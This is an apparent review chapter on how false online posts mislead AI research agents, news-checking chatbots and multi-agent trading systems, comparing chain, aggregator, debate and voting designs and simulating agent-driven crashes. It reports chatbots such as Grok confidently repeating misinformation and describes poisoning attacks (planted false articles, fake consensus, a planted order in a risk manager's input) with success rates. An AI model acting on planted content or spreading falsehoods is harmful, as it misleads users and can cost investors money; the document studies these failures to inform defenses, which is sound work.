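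Three weaker models, which rarely found the right answer even without the false article, are not in the table.

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the agent took it from the false article, so *DRNOISE* also reports how often agents gave the exact answer planted there. GPT-5.4 switched to the planted answer on 80% of the tasks it had solved without the article, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did so on 98% of its own.

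The agents in Shah and Ozgur's test also remained confident. After reading only the false article, GPT-4o reported 90% confidence in the $8.7 million fine, even though the instructions warned every agent that some sources were unreliable and told it to compare several. A system that uses the model's stated confidence to decide whether to act would act on many of these errors.

People using the same search tool did much better, scoring 98% without the false article and 93% with it. This shows the questions were answerable, but the comparison with the models is rough. The human test covered 50 questions from one world, and people answered each question in both conditions, so some may have remembered their first answer.

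### Finding the evidence and using it

The agents often had the evidence they needed, or could easily have found it. In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one true record in all 100 tasks with the false article. But its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and it found a complete set of supporting records in only 16 tasks, down from 45. When the researchers gave it all the records at once, without a search, it answered 91 of 100 tasks correctly despite the false article.

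A simple model shows how stopping early can cause this. Suppose an agent has read a false answer and needs *m* more steps to find the evidence against it. Before each step, it has a probability *s* of stopping and giving the false answer. If it always answers correctly once it has the evidence, then:

P(false answer) = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*

If the agent has a 20% chance of stopping before each of four steps, the probability of a false answer is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. Raising its search limit wouldn't change this, because it stops before reaching the limit.

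Early stopping doesn't explain every failure. In Shah and Ozgur's test, GPT-5 averaged 6.6 searches and page requests with the false article and 6.5 without it. In some runs it read five or six articles, including true ones, and still chose the false figure.

GPT-5.4 scored much higher when a correction was easy to find. With the false article present, its score rose from 12 to 63 out of 100 when the *DRNOISE* researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the right answer. (The score of 12 comes from a single run, so it differs slightly from the average in the table.) A plain notice from the regulator might similarly help an agent assess the Norvale rumour, even if scattered records of the regulator's activities did not.

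Instructions to check the evidence also helped. A general instruction raised GPT-5.4's score to 28, and specific instructions to compare summaries with the underlying records raised it to 67. The specific instructions may help less against other kinds of false post, because the researchers wrote them with this attack in mind.

The false article's format also made a difference. GPT-5.4 switched to the planted answer on 84% of solved tasks when the claim appeared in the original trade article, but on 54% when it appeared in an anonymous forum post. The forum post also expressed some doubt, so the source alone may not explain the lower rate. Presenting the claim as an official audit instead of a trade article made almost no difference.

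A planted document does much less harm if it doesn't answer the exact question. In *Lazy Grounding* (2026), adding true records that answered a closely related question lowered accuracy by an average of 5.9 percentage points. By contrast, *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) reports that agents accepted a false claim 88% of the time when one of ten search results supported it. They accepted it at least 98% of the time when five or more did, so the first result caused most of the harm.

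### Chatbots during breaking news

Live search exposes chatbots to the same kinds of false claims. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *Who gets Grokked the most?* that tens of thousands of X users a day ask Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, to check something they saw there.

Grok has made mistakes during several major news events. Within hours of President Joe Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 election, it produced headlines with the false claim that Vice President Kamala Harris could not appear on the ballot in several states. DW reports that the false information about ballot deadlines covered nine states. Officials from five states then asked Elon Musk to fix the chatbot, according to AFP's *X's AI chatbot spread election misinformation, US officials say* (2024).

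The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025) reports that users who turned to a chatbot during the 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan found more false claims. A month later, DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) described Grok as overconfident and often wrong. Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews* reports that Grok and Google's image search both presented fake pictures as scenes from a train attack near Huntingdon, England. Mantzarlis also reports errors about the Bondi Beach attack and US strikes on Iran.

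These cases don't show how often chatbots fail, because nobody counts the questions they answer correctly. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, has tested leading chatbots on false claims since 2024. The June 2025 figures below are from NewsGuard (2025), and those for August 2024 and August 2025 are from beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025). For both Augusts, the last column is the remainder.

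| Month | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Rejected the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The share of false answers nearly doubled in a year, but the share of correct ones also rose, after chatbots gained web access and stopped declining questions about the news. Among the questions chatbots did answer, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that these changes made chatbots more useful for some questions but led them to spread more misinformation on others.

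NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims a little over 28% of the time in January 2026, about the same rate as in June 2025. The claims changed from one test to the next, so small changes in the rate may reflect harder or easier questions.

Some tests count a refusal to answer as a failure. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, found that Chinese chatbots failed to reject pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Western chatbots. Much of the gap came from Chinese chatbots declining to answer, which leaves the user uninformed but doesn't pass on the false claim.

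### Why the first hours matter

Two tests from 2026 give quite different impressions of chatbots. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) asked six chatbots, including Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, 30 questions based on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Half the questions were neutral and half assumed the story was true. On average, the chatbots rejected the story about three-quarters of the time. They left the story unchallenged less often than search engines did, but the AI summaries above search results left it unchallenged more often than the search results themselves.

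The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) recorded 39 major errors in five months by Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models. Most involved pictures or videos, such as a fake photograph of a damaged aircraft window that Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all called real. The charity did not publish the total number of questions, so we can't calculate an error rate.

Timing may explain part of the difference. Full Fact questioned the chatbots just before publishing its own articles, when there was often little reliable information to find. When it asked again after publication, every model that had been wrong about the aircraft window answered correctly, and some models cited Full Fact's articles. The false stories NPR used first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so many had been online for months by mid-July. In a working paper that NPR describes, errors were also more common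 when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce.

The tests also differed because Full Fact used developer versions of the chatbots, and some of its questions linked to posts instead of including the pictures. OpenAI and Google objected that most people don't use their products this way, and Google said its public Gemini website rejected the same claims when the company retested them. Published corrections didn't always help, as two Gemini models continued to call a fake image of Earth real after Full Fact had debunked it.

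These audits also don't measure how many errors began with a single false post. A chatbot may have read several copies of a claim, misjudged a picture or made something up. When Full Fact asked about a video of a fire in Glasgow, ChatGPT said the video matched footage from an Israeli news outlet and named a street in Tel Aviv. A false post may have suggested the wrong city, but the chatbot seems to have supplied the supporting details itself.

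### Alert systems

Alert systems have to work in those first hours, before fact checkers have published anything. The percentages for research agents and chatbots come from counting wrong answers to questions, so they don't apply directly to alert systems. An alert system has to pick out the few posts that matter from a constant stream, so its number of false alarms also depends on how many posts it reads and how readily it sends a warning.

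An alert system's design would also affect which false posts trigger an alert. A system that waits for an unusual number of posts about a fire might ignore one invented report, but many reposts could trigger it. If a language model judges each post separately, reposts may matter less, but one detailed report could be enough. If someone falsely posted that Norvale's factory was on fire, and no true report had yet contradicted it, the model would have even less evidence to check the claim against than the agents that accepted the $8.7 million fine had.

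The alert's recipient may be able to check the claim. A newsroom can call the factory, and a security team can test a reported software flaw before taking a service offline. Dataminr's warning about the hijacked AP account in 2013 cited a reporter who was inside the White House at the time. An alert that includes the original post, its author and the number of independent witnesses would make such checks easier than one that contains only "fire reported at Norvale".

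## Does passing a false post through several agents weaken it?

Passing a false post through several agents often weakens it, but the effect depends on how the agents work together. In Wang and Saxena's test on eight stocks, false claims changed 75% of decisions made by a single agent, 28% by a chain of agents, 9% when separate analysts reported to an aggregator, and 74% when analysts debated. Two other studies also found that extra agents usually reduced the effect of false information, although one found no arrangement that was safe in every condition. None of the three studies tested whether agents in the safer arrangements still act on genuine breaking news.

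### Chain, aggregator and debate

In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. A news analyst reads the false post about Norvale and writes a note. A risk evaluator turns the note into an assessment, which a trader uses to decide on an order. The later agents see only what the analyst passed on. Agents may also rephrase or expand a claim at each handover, which makes it hard to tell where an error began, according to *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026).

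In an aggregator arrangement, also called a star, several analysts work separately and report to one agent, which combines their views. Suppose three analysts would normally score Norvale 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on a scale from −1 (sell) to +1 (buy), and the agent averages their scores. If the false post lowers only the last score by 1, to −0.9, the average falls by a third as much, from 0.2 to about −0.13. If all three analysts read the post and lower their scores by 1, the average also falls by 1.

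In a debate, analysts of equal rank read one another's views and revise their own. *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026) describes a system in which specialists propose portfolios, criticise each other's proposals and revise their own. One specialist, the "devil's advocate", has instructions to disagree. An analyst in a debate can ask who posted the Norvale rumour, but one who believes it can also repeat it to the others.

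### Wang and Saxena's comparison

Wang and Saxena built one system of each type, all ending in the same trader. The chain had a news analyst and a risk evaluator. The aggregator combined reports from analysts of company fundamentals, technical indicators and sentiment. In the debate, three analysts exchanged views over two rounds, then the trader read the whole record. The researchers tested one example of each kind of fabrication five times per stock, for a total of 200 runs per system.

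| Kind of fabrication | Single agent | Chain | Aggregator | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | 100% | 12% | 12% | 100% |
| Sentiment | 38% | 3% | 0% | 20% |
| Selective evidence | 62% | 47% | 20% | 88% |
| Fake indicators | 88% | 28% | 3% | 78% |
| Fake agreement | 88% | 53% | 10% | 88% |
| Average | 75% | 28% | 9% | 74% |

These rates include only changes between buying, selling and holding, so they are not directly comparable with the main benchmark's 62%, which also includes changes in the number of shares.

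The table compares each system's decisions with those the single agent would have made without the false claim, which can be misleading. Suppose that without a false post, the single agent would hold Norvale and the debate system would buy it. If the post makes the debate system hold too, this counts as no change, even though the post stopped a purchase. When Wang and Saxena compared each system with its own decisions without the false claim, the rates rose to 31% for the chain, 10% for the aggregator and 84% for debate.

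The false claim's key words appeared in an intermediate agent's output in every run, even when the final decision didn't change. An analyst that called the claim unconfirmed would also have used those words, so their appearance doesn't prove that any agent believed it. Wang and Saxena think that the aggregator and the risk evaluator compared the claim with other evidence and gave the trader a more hedged account, which it didn't act on.

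That explanation fits their wording test, in which hedged posts succeeded far less often. But the researchers did not remove the hedges from the summaries to see whether the trader would then act. The aggregator also had little independent evidence, because its three analysts all used the same feed, though they interpreted it in different ways.

### Why debate did not help

Wang and Saxena attribute the failure of debate to a false consensus. All three analysts had read the false claim, and the trader treated their agreement as support for it. *LaunderBench* (2026) reports that research agents can similarly mistake many copies of one source for wide agreement, although several strong and inexpensive models avoid this.

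An attacker wouldn't need to know that the system used debate. In tests on six stocks, Wang and Saxena added a false statement that analysts had unanimously decided to sell. The statement raised the attack's success rate from 97% to 100% against debate and from 83% to 100% against a single agent.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect little from debate alone. *Debate or Vote* (2025) models how agents change their minds after reading one another's answers. Under its assumptions, an agent's belief in the correct answer stays the same on average from one round to the next:

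E[*p*ₜ₊₁ | *p*ₜ] = *p*ₜ

Here *p*ₜ is the agent's belief in the correct answer after round *t*, and E is the expected value. A debate can move an agent towards the truth or away from it, but on average debates favour neither direction. In this model, nearly all the benefit of using several agents comes from the majority vote. If most analysts start by believing the Norvale rumour, neither a vote nor more discussion will reliably correct them.

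*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) compared debate among three agents with a majority vote among three separate answers. The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B to answer common-sense, factual and moral questions. One, two or all three agents read a false passage, and the number was the same for the debate and the vote in each comparison.

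When only one of the three agents had read the false passage, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points less accurate. The two correctly informed agents could outvote the third, but debate gave it a chance to persuade them. With two or three misinformed agents, debate was usually better than the vote, by up to 24 points. But a debate among three misinformed agents was still 16 to 45 points less accurate than a single agent that hadn't read the passage.

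Speaking order also mattered. When another agent disagreed with the misinformed one, it adopted the false answer in 24% to 62% of cases if the misinformed agent had spoken last, but in at most 17% if it had spoken first.

Open discussion can work better when most agents have clean information. *MESA* (2026) tested attacks that corrupted one communication channel at a time. In a customer-service task, the attacker's average success rate was about 35% when the agents were arranged in a chain and 10% when every agent could talk to every other. Agents in the open network could use the other channels to correct the error. In Wang and Saxena's debate, by contrast, every analyst had read the false claim.

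### Rising numbers of false posts

Sua and colleagues measured how much false posts changed an agent's forecasts, even when its trades stayed the same. In their main system, three analyst agents covered social media, company fundamentals and news, and reported to a coordinator, which acted as the aggregator. The system ran on GPT-4o-mini and traded Apple shares using data from November 1 to December 1, 2021.

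The researchers' main measure is the belief shift:

belief shift = average of (forecast with false posts − forecast without them)

If false posts lower a forecast from 0.5 to −0.3, the belief shift is −0.8. The average covers every trading day, so rises and falls can cancel out.

Sua and colleagues added enough false posts to make up 15%, 30%, 45%, 60% or 75% of the posts the social media analyst read. This measures the effect of false posts that reach the analyst, but not how hard it is to get them there. Each result is an average of five runs.

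Posts that were randomly positive or negative did little harm, and the month's return was 0.9 to 2.3 percentage points higher with them. Posts that were always negative did more damage. As their share rose fivefold, from 15% to 75%, the social media analyst's belief shift grew from −0.78 to −1.41 and the coordinator's from −0.41 to −0.59, so both less than doubled. The reduction in the month's return grew much faster, from 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points.

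The coordinator weakened the false signal less than equal weighting would have. If it had weighted the three analysts equally and only the social media analyst had been affected, the coordinator's shift would have been a third of that analyst's. The actual shift was about half of the analyst's at the lowest share of false posts and 42% at the highest.

A second experiment compared a single agent, which read all the information, with a system that had two coordinators. A third experiment tested two designs meant to resist manipulation. In the "bull-bear" design, one coordinator looked only for reasons to buy, another looked only for reasons to sell, and a final coordinator combined their views. In the "triangulation" design, three coordinators each compared a different pair of sources, such as social media and news, and the final coordinator had instructions to favour views that agreed and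 discount outliers.

| System | Final belief shift, 15% false posts | Final belief shift, 75% false posts | Change in monthly return, 15% | Change in monthly return, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | −1.15 | −1.39 | −5.2 points | −5.4 points |
| One coordinator | −0.41 | −0.59 | −0.6 points | −4.4 points |
| Two coordinators | −0.28 | −0.48 | −0.3 points | −1.4 points |
| Bull-bear | −0.40 | −0.59 | −0.5 points | −1.3 points |
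| Triangulation | −0.31 | −0.40 | +0.1 points | −0.8 points |

The single agent did worst on both measures. The bull-bear setup limited the losses, but the final forecast shifted about as much as it did with one ordinary coordinator. At 15% false posts, the coordinator that combined the two specialists' views made the false signal stronger. It shifted by −0.40, while the specialists shifted by only −0.14 and −0.04.

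The researchers repeated the experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The single agent again lost the most at low shares of false posts. Bull-bear now reduced the belief shift substantially, while adding a second ordinary coordinator usually made it slightly larger. Compared with one ordinary coordinator, triangulation was the only design that reduced the final shift at every share of false posts with both models. Giving coordinators different comparisons to make therefore looks more promising than just adding more coordinators.

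However, both models traded the same stock in the same month. Sua and colleagues say results could differ in a long market decline, when false bad news might happen to match a company's real prospects.

The short period also makes one of the study's most striking results unreliable. The Sharpe ratio measures return relative to risk, and the researchers converted it to an annual figure:

annualised Sharpe ratio = √252 × average daily return ÷ standard deviation of daily returns

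The 252 is the usual number of trading days in a year. With only about 21 days of data, the standard error of a single annualised ratio is roughly √(252 ÷ 21), or 3.5, so a few good or bad days can change it a lot. False posts lowered the ratio by about 6 in the one-coordinator system when they made up at least 30% of what the analyst read.

In a supplementary test of TradingAgents, a system that imitates a trading firm, 15% false posts lowered its return by 2.1 points but raised its Sharpe ratio by 7.8, because it took less risk. The Sharpe ratio can therefore be misleading. Sua and colleagues warn against relying on the absolute ratios, and the forecasts and returns are better guides to the damage.

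### No arrangement was always safest

*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested more stocks over a longer period. Its systems traded Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Tesla and Bitcoin on 61 days from January to March 2026. One set used GPT-4.1 models and the other Qwen3 models. Each system had a market data analyst, a social media analyst and a news analyst, and the researchers replaced 10% of the news analyst's articles with fabricated ones.

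They compared a chain and an aggregator with two other arrangements. In one, the analysts decided by majority without discussion. In the other, which is closer to a debate, each analyst read the others' reports and revised its own, and the system then averaged the revised reports.

Na and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the system switched to the action the attacker wanted:

attack success rate = decisions switched to the target ÷ decisions that would otherwise have differed from it

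| Arrangement | GPT-4.1, false news to sell | GPT-4.1, false news to buy | Qwen3, false news to sell | Qwen3, false news to buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.7% | 44.2% | 4.1% | 43.4% |
| Revision after reading others | 1.7% | 14.2% | 29.0% | 85.4% |
| Chain | 5.2% | 41.6% | 23.2% | 77.6% |
| Aggregator | 5.6% | 23.6% | 16.7% | 66.7% |

The last column is the least certain because Qwen3 usually planned to buy anyway, which left only 45 to 106 decisions per arrangement that an attacker could change.

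Majority voting had the lowest success rate in three of the four columns and the highest in the other. With three analysts, one false "buy" vote and one genuine "buy" vote are enough for a majority. With GPT-4.1, at least one unaffected analyst already favoured buying in 44.6% of the relevant cases, close to the 44.2% success rate. When the researchers corrupted two analysts' information, the success rate rose to 68.7%.

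All four arrangements resisted attacks better on average than a single agent when the attacker wanted a purchase. With GPT-4.1, attacks on them succeeded 29% to 48% of the time on average, compared with 70% for the single agent. With Qwen3, the averages were 60% to 82%, compared with 88%. These averages cover fabricated news, planted instructions and changes to an analyst's own instructions, so they don't show how much each arrangement helps against false news alone.

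A low success rate could still come with a large loss. Without false news, the GPT-4.1 voting system beat buying and holding the assets by 12.3 percentage points. Fabricated news that favoured buying cut that lead to 0.3 points. The aggregator's lead fell less, from 5.4 points to 1.4.

In a separate test, Na and colleagues used a fuller GPT-4.1 system with researchers, a trader and a risk manager that made the final decision. Fabricated news succeeded about 20% of the time, while planting a false order in the risk manager's input succeeded at least 95% of the time. Someone with only a social media account couldn't plant that order, but the result shows how much the outcome can depend on the final agent.

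### Why the three studies differ

These studies use "aggregator" for different systems. Wang and Saxena's aggregator wrote a summary for a separate trader, while Na and colleagues' aggregator made the decision itself. The extra step may have made cautious wording more likely to stop the trade. Wang and Saxena counted any change of action, which should have raised their rates, but they also used different models, stocks and false claims.

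All three analysts in Wang and Saxena's study read the same feed containing the false information. In the other two studies, only one of three saw it, so clean reports could dilute it. This difference helps explain why Wang and Saxena's debate failed. It also makes their aggregator's 9% more surprising, and suggests that caution in the summary mattered more than independent evidence.

Even so, across the studies, an agent that reads everything and decides alone is usually the easiest to mislead. The clearest exception is debate among analysts who have all read the same false post, which did no better than a single agent. The benefit of using several agents varies too much to apply the 9% to another system. For fabricated news alone, Na and colleagues' aggregator had rates from 5.6% to 66.7%, depending on the model and the direction of the trade.

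Research on other threats has found similar variation. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) reports how often agents carried out harmful tasks. In browser tasks, a network in which all agents could communicate was the safest arrangement, safer than an agent working alone. In desktop tasks, every multi-agent arrangement was riskier than a single agent.

### Would the aggregator act on real news?

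The main objection to these results is that a system can resist false news by ignoring important news in general. Wang and Saxena report a false-positive rate of about 0% for their aggregator, but they measured it only on ordinary feeds. The aggregator made the same decisions as the single agent on all eight stocks, and each traded only one of them. Eight matches out of eight are compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 31%, even on ordinary feeds. The matches provide almost no evidence about how the system would respond to a genuine report of an arrest.

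If a true report and a false one had the same wording and arrived before prices moved or another outlet responded, the aggregator would receive identical information and change its decision equally often. The false facts changed only 12% of its decisions, so true first reports with the same wording would also change only about 12%. To act on the true reports more often, the system would need further evidence that they were true.

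Sua and colleagues' triangulation design has a similar weakness. Its final coordinator discounts outliers, so it would also discount the social media analyst if that analyst were the first to learn of a real investigation at Norvale. The researchers compared returns with and without false posts over a month but didn't test how the system handled a true story that appeared on social media first.

Na and colleagues didn't test this either. With GPT-4.1 and no false information, their voting system held in 293 of 305 decisions. False news meant to make it sell succeeded 0.7% of the time, which may be partly because its analysts rarely agreed to trade at all.

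Becker and colleagues did include true information when they tested a simpler defence, a one-sentence warning that the extra passage might be unreliable. When all three agents had read a false passage and decided by vote, the warning improved accuracy by up to 18 points. When the passage was true or there was none, the warning did not significantly reduce accuracy. These results may not apply to breaking news, because the models could often answer the test questions without the passage, while a trading agent can't know from its training whether a regulator opened an investigation this morning.

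A fair test would pair each false report with a true one about the same kind of event and show both to each system before either was confirmed. It would then add evidence, such as a second report or a denial, and measure how long each system took to act, because every extra agent adds delay. An aggregator that waits for confirmation might avoid many false alarms, but if Norvale really were under investigation, it might sell only after the price had fallen.

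## Can one post move many separate agents at once?

One post can move many separate agents at once if they read the same feed and react similarly. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) simulated a thinly traded stock and found that one fake headline made the price fall at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 92% of runs with 200 and every run with 300. More than 1,500 live agents once bought the same token within an hour. Agents can also spread a claim by repeating it to one another, but in one simulated social network they shared false news less than real news.

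### Why similar reactions add up

Agents that read the same feed can place thousands of similar orders within minutes without communicating with each other. Repeating a claim usually takes longer, but it reaches agents that never saw the original post, and each copy can look like new support for the claim.

Suppose 10,000 agents each trade $16,000 of the same stock, about as much as Wang and Saxena's GPT-4o-mini agent bought after each piece of false good news. If every agent buys or sells at random, most of the orders cancel out. The typical size of the net flow (purchases minus sales) is then:

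√10,000 × $16,000 = $1.6 million

If one post leads 62% of the agents to buy and the rest do nothing, the net flow is:

0.62 × 10,000 × $16,000 = $99.2 million

The common reaction grows in proportion to the number of agents, *N*, because each extra buyer adds to the total. The typical random flow grows only with the square root of *N*, because each new order is as likely to reduce the total as to add to it. The common reaction is therefore about 6 times the typical random flow with 100 agents, 62 times with 10,000 and 620 times with a million.

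The 62% averages changes of every kind over many claims and stocks, so it is only a convenient figure. Copies of one agent with the same holdings would probably almost all respond to a single post in the same way. The net flow would then be close to either zero or $160 million.

Economists measure the effect of such a flow with Kyle's lambda (λ), the price change per unit of net order flow:

price change = λ × net order flow

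λ is small for a heavily traded stock, because many traders are ready to take the other side of an order, and larger for a thinly traded one. To use invented numbers, suppose net purchases of $1 million raise a large company's share price by 0.01% and Norvale's by 0.1%. The random flow of $1.6 million would hardly move either price. The $99 million would raise the large company's price by about 1% and Norvale's by about 10%.

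In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena inferred this population effect from tests of single agents and did not measure it. They multiplied one agent's order by *N*, the number of agents, and used a rough value of λ, which relates order size to price change, to estimate that the order's effect on the price would cost the agent $5 to $20 in a thinly traded stock. They left open how many agents it would take to start a crash.

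### A simulated crash

For the simulation in their companion paper, Wang and Saxena first tested how three models would manage a holding of 300 shares. The GPT-4o-mini tests could not show how a shareholder would react. The three models were OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash and Google's gemini-3.5-flash. They read an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts, much like the Norvale rumour. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time, nearly always the whole holding.

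The researchers then put agents with these habits into a simulated market for a stock worth $100. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, at staggered times. A sale of 300 shares lowered the price by 12 cents in calm conditions and by up to five times as much in volatile ones. "Value traders", who knew the stock's true worth, bought below $100 and sold above it.

The agents sold faster than the value traders could buy. Two hundred agents together owned 60,000 shares. A gradual seller could sell twice that many over ten minutes and lower the price by only 2.6%, but each agent sold all its shares in one order, and all the orders arrived within about four minutes. With 400 agents, the price fell by about 9.6% on average, then recovered within minutes. The agents' owners ended up 5.2% worse off than if they had kept the shares.

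The agents also overreacted to true news. When the stock's real value fell by 8%, 400 agents pushed the price another 9.6% to 11.1% below its new value.

More agents were needed to crash a deeper market. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. That is about 1% of the agent accounts Robinhood had reported by September 2026, but they would all have to own the same stock and react in the same way. The simulation also assumes that the headline reaches 14 out of 15 agents. Wang and Saxena based this figure on the share of published agent designs that read news, so it doesn't show how many agents would see a particular post.

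### Does variety protect the market?

Wang and Saxena repeated the simulation with different conditions, mostly using DeepSeek agents.

| Change to the simulation | Runs with a crash, 200 agents | Runs with a crash, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% |
| Five kinds of investor | 4% | 100% |
| Headline reaches only half the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Twice as many value traders | 0% | 100% |
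| Each sale split into four orders | 0% | 100% |
| Agents decide every 1 to 10 minutes | 0% | 13% |

The first row comes from a separate set of 30 runs, so its figure differs slightly from the 92% above. Most of the changes raised the number of agents needed for a crash but did not prevent one. Varying how often agents made decisions helped most, but 600 agents on varied schedules still caused a crash in 97% of runs.

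The five kinds of investor, such as a day trader and a buy-and-hold saver, differed by one sentence in their instructions. That difference lowered DeepSeek's rate of selling on the headline from 100% to 67%. But such instructions don't always have the intended effect. *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (2026) reports a test of five risk profiles, from bold to cautious, in two market simulators. More cautious agents generally placed smaller orders, but in five of six combinations of simulator and investor type, at least one step towards caution made the orders larger.

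Mixing models made little difference because all three usually sold on this headline, but they responded differently to other posts. When Wang and Saxena replayed the false AP post from 2013 and the 2023 Pentagon report, DeepSeek and Gemini sold in at least 90% of decisions. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions, usually with the explanation that the report needed confirmation, so neither post would move a market of Luna agents.

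Gemini's result also depended on the researchers' replacing "Barack Obama" with "the President" in the AP post. With the original name, Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the post a hoax. A model that recognises this well-known hoax may still act on a false post it hasn't seen before.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, explain why even a large and varied group can make a common mistake. They separate the part of each agent's trade that corrects a wrong price from the remainder. If the remainder has variance σ² for each agent and an average correlation of ρ between agents, then:

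variance of the average remainder = (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ *N* + ρσ²

As more agents join, the first term of the variance shrinks but the second does not. In a test of seven models trading in 64 scenarios, the second term was an estimated 0.010, about half of one model's variance of 0.021. Averaging any number of these models would therefore remove at most about half the variance. More capable models behaved more alike. Two models from the same company were not significantly more alike than two from different companies.

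The agents' similarity helped when their information was sound. In a simulated market, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Gemini model each kept the price closer to the stock's true value than random traders did. Ross and colleagues then gave every agent eight comments per round claiming that the estimate of the stock's value was 25% to 30% too high. When only language models were trading, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times its level with random traders alone. These comments were a much stronger influence than one false post would be, because they appeared in every round and included instructions to trade on the lower estimate.

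Agents with different holdings can act differently. Ross and colleagues attribute much of the remaining similarity between model families to their simulated agents starting with identical portfolios. Agents with the same portfolio run out of cash or shares at about the same time. Real customers own different stocks, and an agent with no Norvale shares can't sell any unless it is allowed to sell short. But when Wang and Saxena varied the number of shares each agent owned, 200 agents still caused a crash in every run.

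### Live trading

Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, collected daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 mostly technology stocks from February to November 2026. When all three recommended buying or selling the same stock, they unanimously said "buy" 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% after a fall. The correlation between their errors was 0.96, which Zhang converts into an effective number of independent voters:

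3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.96) = 1.03

By this measure, three models provided little more independent judgement than one. But the correlation comes largely from their agreement, since models that all recommend buying are right or wrong together. Zhang also left out "hold" decisions, which hides some disagreement. DeepSeek recommended selling in 27.5% of all its calls, compared with 1.8% for Claude.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest live record. For 21 days, 3,505 agents running on the same Qwen3 model traded 12 cryptocurrency tokens with their owners' money. On March 1, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents (45%) bought the same token within an hour. The study recorded ordinary trading, so it doesn't show how the agents would have responded to a false post.

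They also counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten agents sold within ten minutes. That is a low threshold for a market that averaged about 100 recorded actions in the same amount of time. 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods with both buyers and sellers, so agents on the same model often disagreed. The average overlap between two agents' portfolios did rise, from 0.30 to 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of this increase may have come from the rules, which periodically removed the weakest token and left agents fewer to choose from.

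Agents may also converge because software shows them the same options. On a later platform, Barton and colleagues found that 46.5% of new positions were in the nine assets on a display of the biggest movers, compared with 8.9% expected by chance. Agents chose the third-ranked gainer, which was on the display, 1.81 times as often as the fourth, which wasn't. A feed that ranks posts by popularity might also steer many agents toward one false claim.

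Experiments on herding seem to show the opposite. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic studies of whether investors copy others and found that AI agents relied mostly on their private information. In a similar experiment reported in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), models followed their private information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for people, and copied a chain of earlier traders in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people. The models copied somewhat more when told to maximise profit.

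However, these experiments give each investor separate information. If 10,000 agents all read the same Norvale post, they could ignore one another and still sell at the same time.

### When agents repeat the claim

Whether a repeated claim keeps spreading depends on how many new repetitions each one causes:

*R* = new readers per repetition × share of those readers who repeat it

If *R*, the average number of repetitions each post leads to, stays below 1, the claim fades, and the expected total number of posts, including the original, is 1 ÷ (1 − *R*). An *R* of 0.8 gives five posts, and an *R* of 0.95 gives 20. If *R* is above 1, the claim can keep spreading until there are no new readers left. If each post reaches ten new agents, the claim fades only if fewer than one in ten repeats it.

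Automated accounts can raise both numbers by reaching more people and making posts more attractive to share. *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) models a network in which people have short feeds and reshare the posts that seem best to them. Bots add worthless posts that can seem better than they are. The quality of what people shared dropped sharply once people followed about 1% or more of the bots. Targeting popular accounts added little harm below that level and reduced it above, because the worthless posts were concentrated in a few feeds. The model describes a sustained campaign aimed at people, so its 1% threshold doesn't apply to one post read by agents.

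*MOSAIC* (Liu, Le and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network with language models in place of people. The network started with 50 agents and added up to two more at each of 40 steps. With GPT-4o and no fact-checking, false articles made up 10% of the posts but received only 2 of the 86 shares. In studies of human networks, by contrast, false news has spread faster than true news. Many of the false stories were already widespread, so the model may have recognised some of them, which it could not do with a new rumour about Norvale.

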